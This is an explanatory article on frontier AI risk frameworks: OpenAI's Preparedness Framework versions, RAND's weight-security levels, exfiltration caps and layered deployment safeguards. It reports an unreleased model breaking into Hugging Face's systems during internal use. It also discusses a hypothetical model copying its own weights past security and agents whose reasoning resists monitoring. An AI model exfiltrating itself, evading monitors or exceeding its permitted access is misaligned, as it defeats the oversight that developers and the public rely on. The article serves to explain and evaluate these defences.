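# Asset protection, deployment restriction and development restriction in frontier AI risk frameworks

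## The three families of mitigation and what triggers them

A frontier AI risk framework is a published policy in which a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it will test them for the ability to cause severe harm and what it will do at each level of danger. The first appeared in autumn 2023. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. A few days later ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR that had helped write the policy, described the general pattern for other companies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed with its own document in December. *Scaling AI Safely*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, describes OpenAI's document as similar in structure, with new terms.

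OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sorted its main responses under three headings. Asset protection guards the model against theft. Restricting deployment limits who may use the model and in what form. Restricting development stops work that would make the model more capable, or allows it only under certain conditions. OpenAI made these promises voluntarily and reserved the right to change them. In a progress report before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) called the framework "a living document", and two months later it replaced the Beta.

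### Weights, training and tests

A frontier model is a large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on text or tasks, compares the result with what the developer wants, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of the same process that starts from trained weights and uses a narrower set of examples. Developers use it to make a model helpful or to make it refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can also use it to remove those refusals, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A customer who uses the model through a website only sends and receives text, and has no access to the weights.

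An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI sketched several for the Beta. In one, students with some coursework in biology try to write instructions for producing a dangerous agent, and testers compare how well they do with a search engine alone and with both a search engine and the model. In another, the model tries to buy extra server space. An evaluation suite is the fixed set of such tests that a developer bases its judgement on.

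A dangerous ability does no damage by itself, and often the same ability makes the model useful. A program that finds security holes, for example, can help to close them. The case for tying commitments to abilities is mostly about timing. Testers can measure an ability before it harms anyone, and by the time harm appears, it may be irreversible. Protections also take time to build, and OpenAI gave hardening security as an example of work that needs lead time. A company that has already finished an expensive model also has a strong incentive to find it safe enough. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it proposed yearly safety drills, partly to test its habits against "the pressures of our business or our culture". A framework therefore consists largely of conditional promises that if tests show a certain ability, the company will have a certain protection in place before it goes further.

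### The Beta's levels and baselines

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk in the Beta: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, acquire resources and copy itself without supervision. It was looking for catastrophic risks, which it defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people.

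Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. On the CBRN scale, a Low model was about as useful to a would-be weapon-maker as a textbook. A Medium model gave experts meaningful help with a known threat. At High, a person with an introductory university course could make a known threat with the model's help, or an expert could devise a new one. At Critical, anyone could make a known threat, an expert could create a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known ones, or the model could run the whole engineering process through connected equipment. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. One category was enough to trigger a commitment, so a model rated High in one category and Low in the other three fell under the rules for High.

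OpenAI gave each model two scores per category. The pre-mitigation score measured the model's worst-case risk without safety measures. Testers used the best prompts they could find and also tested versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse. The post-mitigation score came from running the same evaluations with safety measures in place. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled.

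The three "safety baselines" attach to these scores as follows.

- Asset protection depends on the pre-mitigation score. If any category reaches High, or a forecast puts it there, OpenAI must have hardened its security by the time the model gets to that level. The suggested measures include restricting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments.
- Deployment depends on the post-mitigation score. OpenAI may deploy only models that score Medium or below.
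- Further development also depends on the post-mitigation score, with the bar one level higher: High or below. Work that makes the model safer may continue regardless. If the pre-mitigation score is Critical, OpenAI also needs dependable evidence that the model will not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly instructs it to.

Security depends on the pre-mitigation score and release on the post-mitigation score because OpenAI distinguished the risks of possessing a frontier model from the risks of its active use. It assigned "containment measures" to the former and "deployment mitigations" to the latter. Possession is risky even if the company never sells access, since someone might copy the weights from its server. A thief can then remove the refusals, so the pre-mitigation score is the one that matters for security. Customers use the model with its protections on, so the post-mitigation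 score is at least the relevant one for release.

The three families overlap. The Beta treats running a model only in restricted environments as a security measure, but this also limits deployment. OpenAI also allowed that giving access only to trusted parties might count as a mitigation and bring a model back to Medium. Repeating the same evaluations would probably not show the effect of this restriction, because the model gives the same answers regardless of who has access. OpenAI later abandoned the re-run method as "flawed".

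### Three hypothetical models

The rules are easiest to follow with cases. Suppose OpenAI, under the Beta, has three models on its servers.

The biology model can guide a student who has taken one introductory course through making a known biological threat, which rates High. OpenAI removes some material from the model's training data and trains it to refuse. When the tests are re-run, the student gets no meaningful help but an expert still gets some, so the model scores Medium. The hacking model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in any software without human help, which rates Critical. With its safety measures on, it can still carry out an attack if someone gives it a detailed strategy, which rates High. The escape model can copy its own weights out of OpenAI's systems past the security in place at the time, which rates Critical for autonomy, and nothing OpenAI has tried lowers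 the score.

| Model | Before and after mitigation | Asset protection | Deployment | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model | High, then Medium | Applies | May go ahead | May go ahead |
| Hacking model | Critical, then High | Applies, against more capable thieves | Must wait for Medium | May go ahead, given the evidence on alignment |
| Escape model | Critical, then Critical | Applies | Must wait for Medium | Must stop, except for safety work |

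The biology model is the ordinary case. It is close to one of the two scenarios that OpenAI worked through, although that scenario concerned persuasion. The developer can release the model to customers, but the security baseline still applies because a thief would get the version rated High.

OpenAI is allowed to keep improving the hacking model but not to release it, because the risk threshold for restricting development is one level above the threshold for restricting deployment. OpenAI's most dangerous model may therefore be one that no one outside the company has seen. The condition about alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend, is the only part of the baselines that deals directly with what such a model might do on its own.

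The escape model shows a limit of the development baseline, because stopping the training leaves the existing weights as dangerous as before. Protection has to come from security. Security also affects the model's score, because OpenAI defined this form of Critical autonomy relative to "current prevailing security". Better defences could therefore take the model below the Critical threshold without any change to its weights.

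These mitigations can apply before a model reaches the level in question. In OpenAI's other scenario, the staff who run the tests discover a much better prompting technique and now project that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training based on this forecast alone until mitigations are ready. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, the company's leadership decides, and the board can overrule the decision.

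### Five routes to harm

The three families make sense only in relation to the ways in which a model can do damage. There are five that matter.

- Theft of the model. An outsider, or an employee, copies the weights and runs the model without any of the developer's controls.
- Misuse through the product. A customer with ordinary access gets the model to help with an attack or a weapon.
- Misbehaviour in use. A released model, working on someone's behalf, takes a harmful action that nobody asked for.
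- Misbehaviour during training or internal use. The model does the same thing inside the developer's own operations, before release or without one.
- The same ability at another developer. A competitor builds an equally capable model and protects it less, or gives the weights away.

The Beta mainly addressed theft and misuse. It covered a model's own misbehaviour with some tests in the autonomy category and the one sentence about alignment, which the later commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls "extremely frustrating". OpenAI wrote little about other developers beyond encouraging them to adopt similar policies.

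Models have since misbehaved during training or internal use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No customer was involved and nobody had stolen anything. OpenAI concluded from this, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it should not rely on sandboxing alone (running the model in an isolated computing environment).

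### From the Beta to version 2

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the Beta with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dropped the Low and Medium levels on the grounds that they had played no operational part. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes the two remaining thresholds as High capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability, which could open unprecedented ones.

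The larger change is that the levels in version 2 measure capability, whereas those in the Beta measured risk, which safety measures could lower. A model that reaches High now remains High whatever its safeguards, but OpenAI may still deploy it if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A written Safeguards Report replaces the post-mitigation score. For each way the harm could occur, staff list the safeguards against it and the evidence that each one works. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation to the leadership. This deals with the password problem, since identity checks can now count as evidence in their own right. It also replaces a fixed ceiling with a judgement, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the text specifies no level of assurance and so commits the company to little.

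The asset-protection trigger barely changed. A High capability in any tracked category calls for security controls at a "High standard". The other requirements at High vary by category. For biological and chemical capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For cybersecurity, it requires the same safeguards, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment, because a model that can break into other people's systems might also get past OpenAI's own monitoring. For AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, the table of requirements lists only security controls at High. A Critical capability in any category requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

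OpenAI also changed some of its thresholds and categories. The Critical level in cybersecurity used to require exploits across all software projects, but now exploits across many hardened, real-world critical systems are enough. The Critical level in biology no longer includes enabling anyone to create a known threat. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new list of "research categories", which it studies without committing to a threshold. It split up model autonomy, keeping self-improvement as a tracked category and moving long-range autonomy and self-replication to the research list.

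The outcomes for the hypothetical models are different under version 2. OpenAI can still release the biology model if the Safeguards Report convinces the leadership. Work on the hacking model must stop until a Critical standard exists. This is stricter than the Beta, which let development continue if the post-mitigation score was High. The rules for the escape model are looser, at least on paper. Its ability is closest to the research category for autonomous replication, and OpenAI's listed response is to make that category a tracked one, which does not automatically halt work.

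Version 2 also covers more of the routes to harm. It separates safeguards against a "malicious user" from safeguards against a "misaligned model". It also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements when another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but only if OpenAI rigorously confirms the facts, publicly acknowledges the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer. This clause adapts OpenAI's conduct to the other developer's model but does not reduce the harm that model can do.

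### What other developers call these things

Anthropic's first policy already separated the risks of merely possessing a model ("containment") from the risks of using it ("deployment"), and the Beta's distinction is close to a copy. Anthropic's 2024 revision attached a Security Standard and a Deployment Standard to its AI Safety Levels, a scale of increasing danger. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, has "security mitigations" and "deployment mitigations". The security headings correspond to asset protection and the deployment headings to deployment restriction. Neither 2024 text has a parallel set of standards for development restriction. In both, a halt is a fallback if the other measures are not ready in time.

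DeepMind and OpenAI use the word "critical" differently. DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, while OpenAI reserves Critical for the higher of its two thresholds. DeepMind's levels often describe abilities closer to OpenAI's lower threshold, High.

### The version in force

As of 1 December 2026, the latest known version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was Version 2, published in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August it announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects that decision with Astra, a model then approaching the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

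The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first, and described the required safeguards, with a link to the framework of April 2025. OpenAI had paused some training in the meantime. At the end of September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

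Some of the practice has therefore moved ahead of the published rules. By November, OpenAI was requiring one safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. Version 2 does not include this sequence of reviews. The thresholds may also change. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports on an essay of 30 November in which OpenAI proposes shared industry thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI treats as the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Safeguards would then be required at a given level of general ability, even if no test had yet found a particular dangerous skill.

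## Asset protection: keeping the model from being stolen

The other safeguards depend on asset protection, because they work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model.

### What a thief gains

When a customer uses a hosted model, the developer can filter the request, train the model to refuse it, log the exchange and close the account. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model on other computers without the filter, log or account. The copied model keeps its trained refusals, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning. Some developers acknowledge this in their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks, quotes the coding-model developer Magic as saying that its deployment safeguards are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession". Amazon also gives the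 removal of guardrails as a reason to protect the weights.

A thief also avoids most of the cost of developing a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. At that price, $1,000 buys 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks a thief might infer it from them.

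A developer can withdraw a product or tighten a filter, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to guard than the other things a thief might want. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model, however, take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read the file. Most protective measures rely on one of these two facts.

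### The measures one by one

The simplest measure is to limit access to a short list of named people, as in the Beta. RAND gives numerical limits for a system that should withstand criminal gangs and dishonest employees. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits what comes out, 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Nobody keeps permanent access, and two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

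Part of this dispute goes away if staff can use the model without being able to read the file that contains its weights. RAND proposes approved interfaces that accept an input and return only the result. These are harder to design than they sound, because even a function that returns one weight at a time lets an engineer copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. Restricting access also hinders safety research. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) gives its users full access to the weights, which makes it incompatible with the arrangements RAND recommends.

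Research secrets, the methods that make training cheaper or models better, need a different kind of protection. A stolen method may help someone train a dangerous model, though it does not give them one. In the Beta, OpenAI proposed dividing these secrets into compartments, so that each person learns only what their own work requires. This also slows research, because people make progress by hearing about each other's results. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that research secrets are difficult to protect because the knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people, and some of it can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND concludes that such secrets are harder to protect than weights, but that protecting them is not hopeless.

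Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the key can read them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption in storage and in transit, together with logging and approval by several people. Encryption helps if someone steals a disk, but much less if an attacker has taken over the system that runs the model. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that this system must decrypt the weights before it can use them. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production. According to METR's comparison, Amazon says its cloud hardware already provides confidential computing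 properties.

Insiders may also steal model weights. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribing or extorting staff and placing someone in a job at the company. OpenAI screens its employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. RAND's higher security levels add occasional integrity tests for staff and vetting of investors. Screening cannot predict how someone will act under pressure two years later, so the short access list and the two-person rule still matter after everyone has passed. They also help against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's laptop gains that employee's access.

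The Beta's remaining suggestion was to allow inference, the running of a trained model, only in restricted environments. In the strictest version RAND describes, engineers may do anything they like with the weights, but only in a room where the computers have no outside connection and no storage device may enter or leave. This can work for research but not for a product that the public reaches over the internet, so even RAND's most demanding design makes an exception for weights in production use.

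OpenAI applied several of these measures in August 2026, after its warning about Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that the company introduced isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. The pause suggests that some of the work on Astra had been done under weaker protection.

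### How fast a terabyte can leave

Because the weights are so large, a developer can also slow theft by capping outgoing traffic. A one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits) would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to transfer over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second. With a cap of 10 megabits a second, it would take 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

This assumes that the thief needs the whole file, which is probably too optimistic. Developers often store each weight with 16 bits, but models still work decently with 4, so a thief could leave three quarters of the data behind. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The table shows the combined effect of these reductions. Its last column uses a much tighter limit that RAND suggests for a server where researchers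 run their own code.

| What the thief takes | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file (1 terabyte) | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 285 years |
| A 4-bit copy (250 gigabytes) | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 71 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy (62.5 gigabytes) | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 18 years |

RAND therefore advises developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

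The calculation also assumes that data can leave by only one route. A popular service runs copies of the model on many servers. If each server may send 10 megabits a second, a thief who controls a hundred of them and takes a different hundredth of the file from each again needs only 2.2 hours, so the cap has to apply to the servers' combined output. The total also matters when researchers have individual quotas. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each receive one gigabyte a month, with about 50 accounts in all. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take the full terabyte. Someone who had taken over all 50 accounts would need 20 months, and could have a quarter of a 4-bit copy in under six weeks.

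A cap on outbound data slows a theft, which helps only if someone is monitoring the network. If the transfer takes nine days, a security team has a fair chance of noticing it and cutting the connection, but if it takes 2.2 hours, it may finish before anyone has understood the alert. A cap enforced by software also fails if the attacker takes over that software, which is why RAND wants it built into hardware from its fourth security level upwards. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a terabyte drive.

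RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views may be right about different systems. A server that returns only text can work under a low cap because text is small. A research cluster constantly moves weights and intermediate results, so a cap low enough to prevent theft might also stop the research.

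Limits on outgoing data have the further advantage of applying no matter who sends the data. The hypothetical model that can copy its own weights out of OpenAI's systems would have to send the same terabyte through the same connection as a human thief would. However, a model that can defeat the security around it may also be able to remove the limit.

### RAND's five security levels

"Strong security" means little unless we know which attackers it should stop. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the most capable attacker a system could probably withstand at each level. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

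- SL1 stops amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who send the same crude attack to thousands of targets. It needs ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor login.
- SL2 stops professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. The weights stay on servers and never on laptops, and outside specialists test the defences.
- SL3 stops crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders. This is where the approved interfaces, the access limits and an insider-threat programme come in.
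- SL4 stops the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than a hundred of them a year. Critical protections move from software into hardware.
- SL5 stops most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Outside production use, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, and nobody enters unsupervised.

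To build the scale, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker. It generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the corresponding attack. Some of the attacks are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND also stresses that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent software security but an unguarded server room has poor security.

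The scale rests on the judgement of about thirty experts. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone to thinking that no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. It also thinks its estimates may be too low, since the best attacks tend to stay secret for years. The levels are therefore a useful common vocabulary, but installing everything on the SL4 list does not show that a company can keep out an intelligence agency.

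### What developers promise, and what they have done

Eleven of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025 include measures to protect model weights. The exception is the policy of Naver, a South Korean company. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. For most of the others, the RAND level has to be inferred from the attackers they name, as in the right-hand column of the table.

| Developer | Commitment or claim | Nearest RAND level |
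|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High protection against criminals, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state programmes | About SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | A recommended level for each dangerous capability | SL2 to SL4 |
| Microsoft | For high-risk models, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | About SL3 |
| xAI | Claims protection sufficient against a motivated non-state actor | About SL3 |
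| G42 | At its highest level, resistance to concerted theft attempts with state support | SL4 or higher |
| Meta | At its critical level, a small number of experts with access, and protection as far as feasible and practicable | None stated |
| OpenAI | A list of required practices for High models | None stated |

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's policy was version 2.2, since replaced, which applied the ASL-3 Security Standard to models at the third of the company's AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It had to model the threats, follow recognised security frameworks, arrange independent tests by expert attackers, and document how the model would be protected on a partner's computers. The standard covered state programmes only if they used broad techniques, so it did not cover an intelligence agency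 that developed a new attack especially for Anthropic.

DeepMind recommends only SL2 for a model that gives people with low to medium resources significant help towards a biological or chemical attack, and for the corresponding cyber capability. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND describes as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a developer could follow the recommendation and still be exposed to an employee stealing the weights. DeepMind reserves SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it at about the cost of human teams. It adds that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together. This makes some sense, since expensive security at one company achieves less if a thief can get an equivalent model from another, but it leaves open what DeepMind will do if the others decline.

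OpenAI does not specify which attackers its security measures are meant to withstand. In version 2, it requires layered defences, minimal access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock incident response and independent audits. Its later governance framework adds certification under general standards such as ISO 27001. An auditor can confirm that these practices exist, but that would not establish whether they would stop a criminal group, let alone a state.

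It is harder to tell how much security developers have achieved. xAI writes that it "has implemented" sufficient standards, but most of the other statements are promises about models that reach some future threshold. Audit results go mainly to the company's own management. RAND's 2026 report on research secrets says only that the measures at its lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". No company in METR's comparison claims SL5, which RAND in 2024 considered impossible to achieve. By 2026 a dedicated standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, had appeared in a first version, with requirements for data centres that would have to resist attacks at that level. A cautious reading is that SL1 and SL2 are probably common, that some developers claim something like SL3 without much public evidence, and that SL5 is still a plan.

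### Should a High model be safe from a state?

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, thought OpenAI's Beta was far too lax on this point. In its comments to OpenAI, it proposed that security should prevent everyone except state-sponsored attackers from stealing a model rated Medium, and prevent everyone, "including a state-sponsored actor spending billions on its program", from stealing a model rated High. It called the standard for High models "military-level" security. Its main example was biology, where it considered the security of the time unacceptable for training a High model.

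In RAND's terms, this means requiring SL5 at OpenAI's lower threshold, and the obvious objection is that it would be slow and costly. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. SL5 would require new hardware, rebuilt data centres and probably help from national security agencies, and some of this could take years. Staff would also have to put security before keeping the service running. For example, a production fault that could be fixed only by plugging an outside device into the isolated network would have to wait.

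The thief to worry about may not always be a state. The Beta did not set one security standard for every High model. In its worked scenarios, OpenAI spoke of preventing theft by the "relevant actors", which for a persuasive model would likely include foreign disinformation groups. By the same logic, a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon is most valuable to a small group without experts, and less valuable to a state with a weapons laboratory. But states would very much want a model that finds unknown software flaws. These differences support matching security to the capability, as DeepMind does, though they do not support DeepMind's particular choice of SL2.

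SaferAI's position is still stronger than this suggests. A state that steals a model could pass it to an allied group or lose it to a hacker, and novices could then get it after all. High models also tend to be good at many things, so one rated High for biology may have other abilities that a state would want.

The disagreement is about what should happen until the required security exists. Taken literally, SaferAI's rule would have stopped OpenAI from training any High model, because nobody could meet its condition. In effect, it would have been a development restriction. Anyone who thinks a pause of several years is worse than some risk of state theft will want a lower standard, but they should say explicitly that they accept this risk. OpenAI does not do so in either of its frameworks.

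### What security leaves open

Even perfect security would block only one route to harm, theft of the model. However well OpenAI guards the weights, the biology model could still answer a dangerous question from a paying customer.

A competitor can also copy much of what a model can do without stealing its weights. In distillation, someone sends many questions to a model and trains a second model on its answers. xAI is especially concerned about reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. In its policy, quoted by METR, xAI describes training on these traces as "highly effective in quickly reproducing advanced capabilities" with a fraction of the original computation, and says it takes measures against their large-scale extraction.

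Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to stop someone from copying a model by training on its answers, because the developer has to send those answers to customers. A million answers of a thousand words each come to roughly 6 gigabytes of text, which passes through a 10-megabit connection in about 80 minutes. RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can query the model and monitoring for suspicious patterns within and across accounts, in case the copier has opened hundreds. It considers these defences less reliable than most conventional security measures. A patient copier who spreads the questions out looks a lot like a set of ordinary customers. Refusals may give some protection, since the copier cannot train on answers the model never gave, but the copy would still learn general skills in biology or programming.

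Finally, other developers can catch up, and some publish their weights for anyone to download. Once they do, as RAND notes, there is no point in guarding individual copies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The lag for a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter. But if it is close to four months, keeping a model secret mostly delays when people who could never have broken into the developer's servers can download something comparable.

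The delay can still be useful. If a model finds software flaws, for example, defenders have a few months to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool, provided that the developer lets the defenders use it. But if SL5 takes years to build and the lead lasts only months, a developer that starts when a dangerous model appears cannot expect to protect that model. It would have to invest in SL5 for models that it has not yet trained.

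## Deployment restriction: who gets the model and with what safeguards

Good security keeps a model under its developer's control, but the developer still has to decide who may use it and for what. It can restrict deployment by limiting access or adding safeguards. Limiting access can mean keeping the model in-house, releasing it in stages, admitting only users the developer has checked, or withholding some abilities from most customers. Safeguards are technical measures applied to a model in use, such as training it to refuse certain requests, running separate programs that block dangerous text, and closing the accounts of people who misuse the product.

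The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes a similar distinction in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). It classes identity checks, access tiers and staged releases as access control, and treats trained refusals and usage monitoring separately. It puts removing dangerous training data in another group because this changes what the model learns.

An access rule fails when the wrong person gets in, for example with a false application or a stolen password, while a safeguard fails when someone finds a way to get a dangerous answer despite it. To some extent, access rules and safeguards can replace each other. The Forum notes that a model with more reliable behaviour might need fewer limits on access, and developers relax some safeguards for users they have vetted.

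Access limits and safeguards both depend on the developer hosting the model. If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards as easily as someone who stole them could. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, found only limited progress in protecting models with published weights.

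### One request through the layers

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model for a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. The steps below combine measures OpenAI describes for Astra with others Anthropic uses for Claude, so any one product may not have all of them in this order.

The system first checks the customer's account. If the customer belongs to a vetted group of security testers, the model may be allowed to answer. If OpenAI has assessed the account as higher risk, the model refuses more kinds of requests than it would for an ordinary customer.

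An input classifier then checks the request. This is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that sorts text into harmful and harmless. If it flags the request, the system can refuse it or pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic does the latter with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. TechSpot reports that flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the classifier flags a harmless question by mistake, the customer therefore still gets an answer, though probably a worse one.

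If the request passes, the model may still refuse it because of its training. OpenAI tested Astra on a set of jailbreaks, which are requests written to get round a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of safeguards are still needed for the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

An output classifier checks an answer as the model produces it, because customers see the text immediately and the developer can't take back words they have already read. The classifier has to reassess the unfinished answer with each new token so that the system can stop the model midway.

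In the last layer of safeguards, developers review conversations after they end to look for patterns of misuse. Forty related questions about a software flaw from one account are more suspicious than a single question, which might come from a student. OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk users to connect separate conversations. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of traffic, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. If a pattern looks malicious, the developer can ban the user.

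Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, need a further check because they may cause harm that their users did not request. OpenAI runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action, while a task run through the API ends. However, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions.

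### Limits on access in practice

OpenAI combined access limits and safeguards when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Because the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to expand access through Daybreak, its programme for defensive users. The version for everyone else can review code for security problems and write patches, but Campus Technology reports that it refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real.

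OpenAI also staggered the general release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow within days. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that users were frustrated by the wait and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised broader access soon.

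The restriction on cyber abilities is harder for OpenAI to maintain because the people it most wants to admit are also potential customers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. That would give OpenAI a reason to widen its trusted group even if its safeguards had not improved, and outsiders have little way to tell whether better safeguards were the reason.

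Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, with different access rules for each. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as the public version and Mythos 5 as the version with some safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which involves the US government. TechSpot reports that selected biology researchers also received access. Anthropic intends to admit more people through a trusted access programme.

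Anthropic first limited access to its Mythos-level models, and safeguards later allowed it to loosen that limit. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recalls that when the company first previewed these models, it said broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. As an example of the risk, the article reports that Mythos took 31 minutes in testing to write an exploit for a known flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

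Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, the public version still has the restricted abilities. Someone who defeats Fable's cybersecurity safeguards gets something close to Mythos without applying for access, so the access restriction is only as effective as the classifiers that enforce it.

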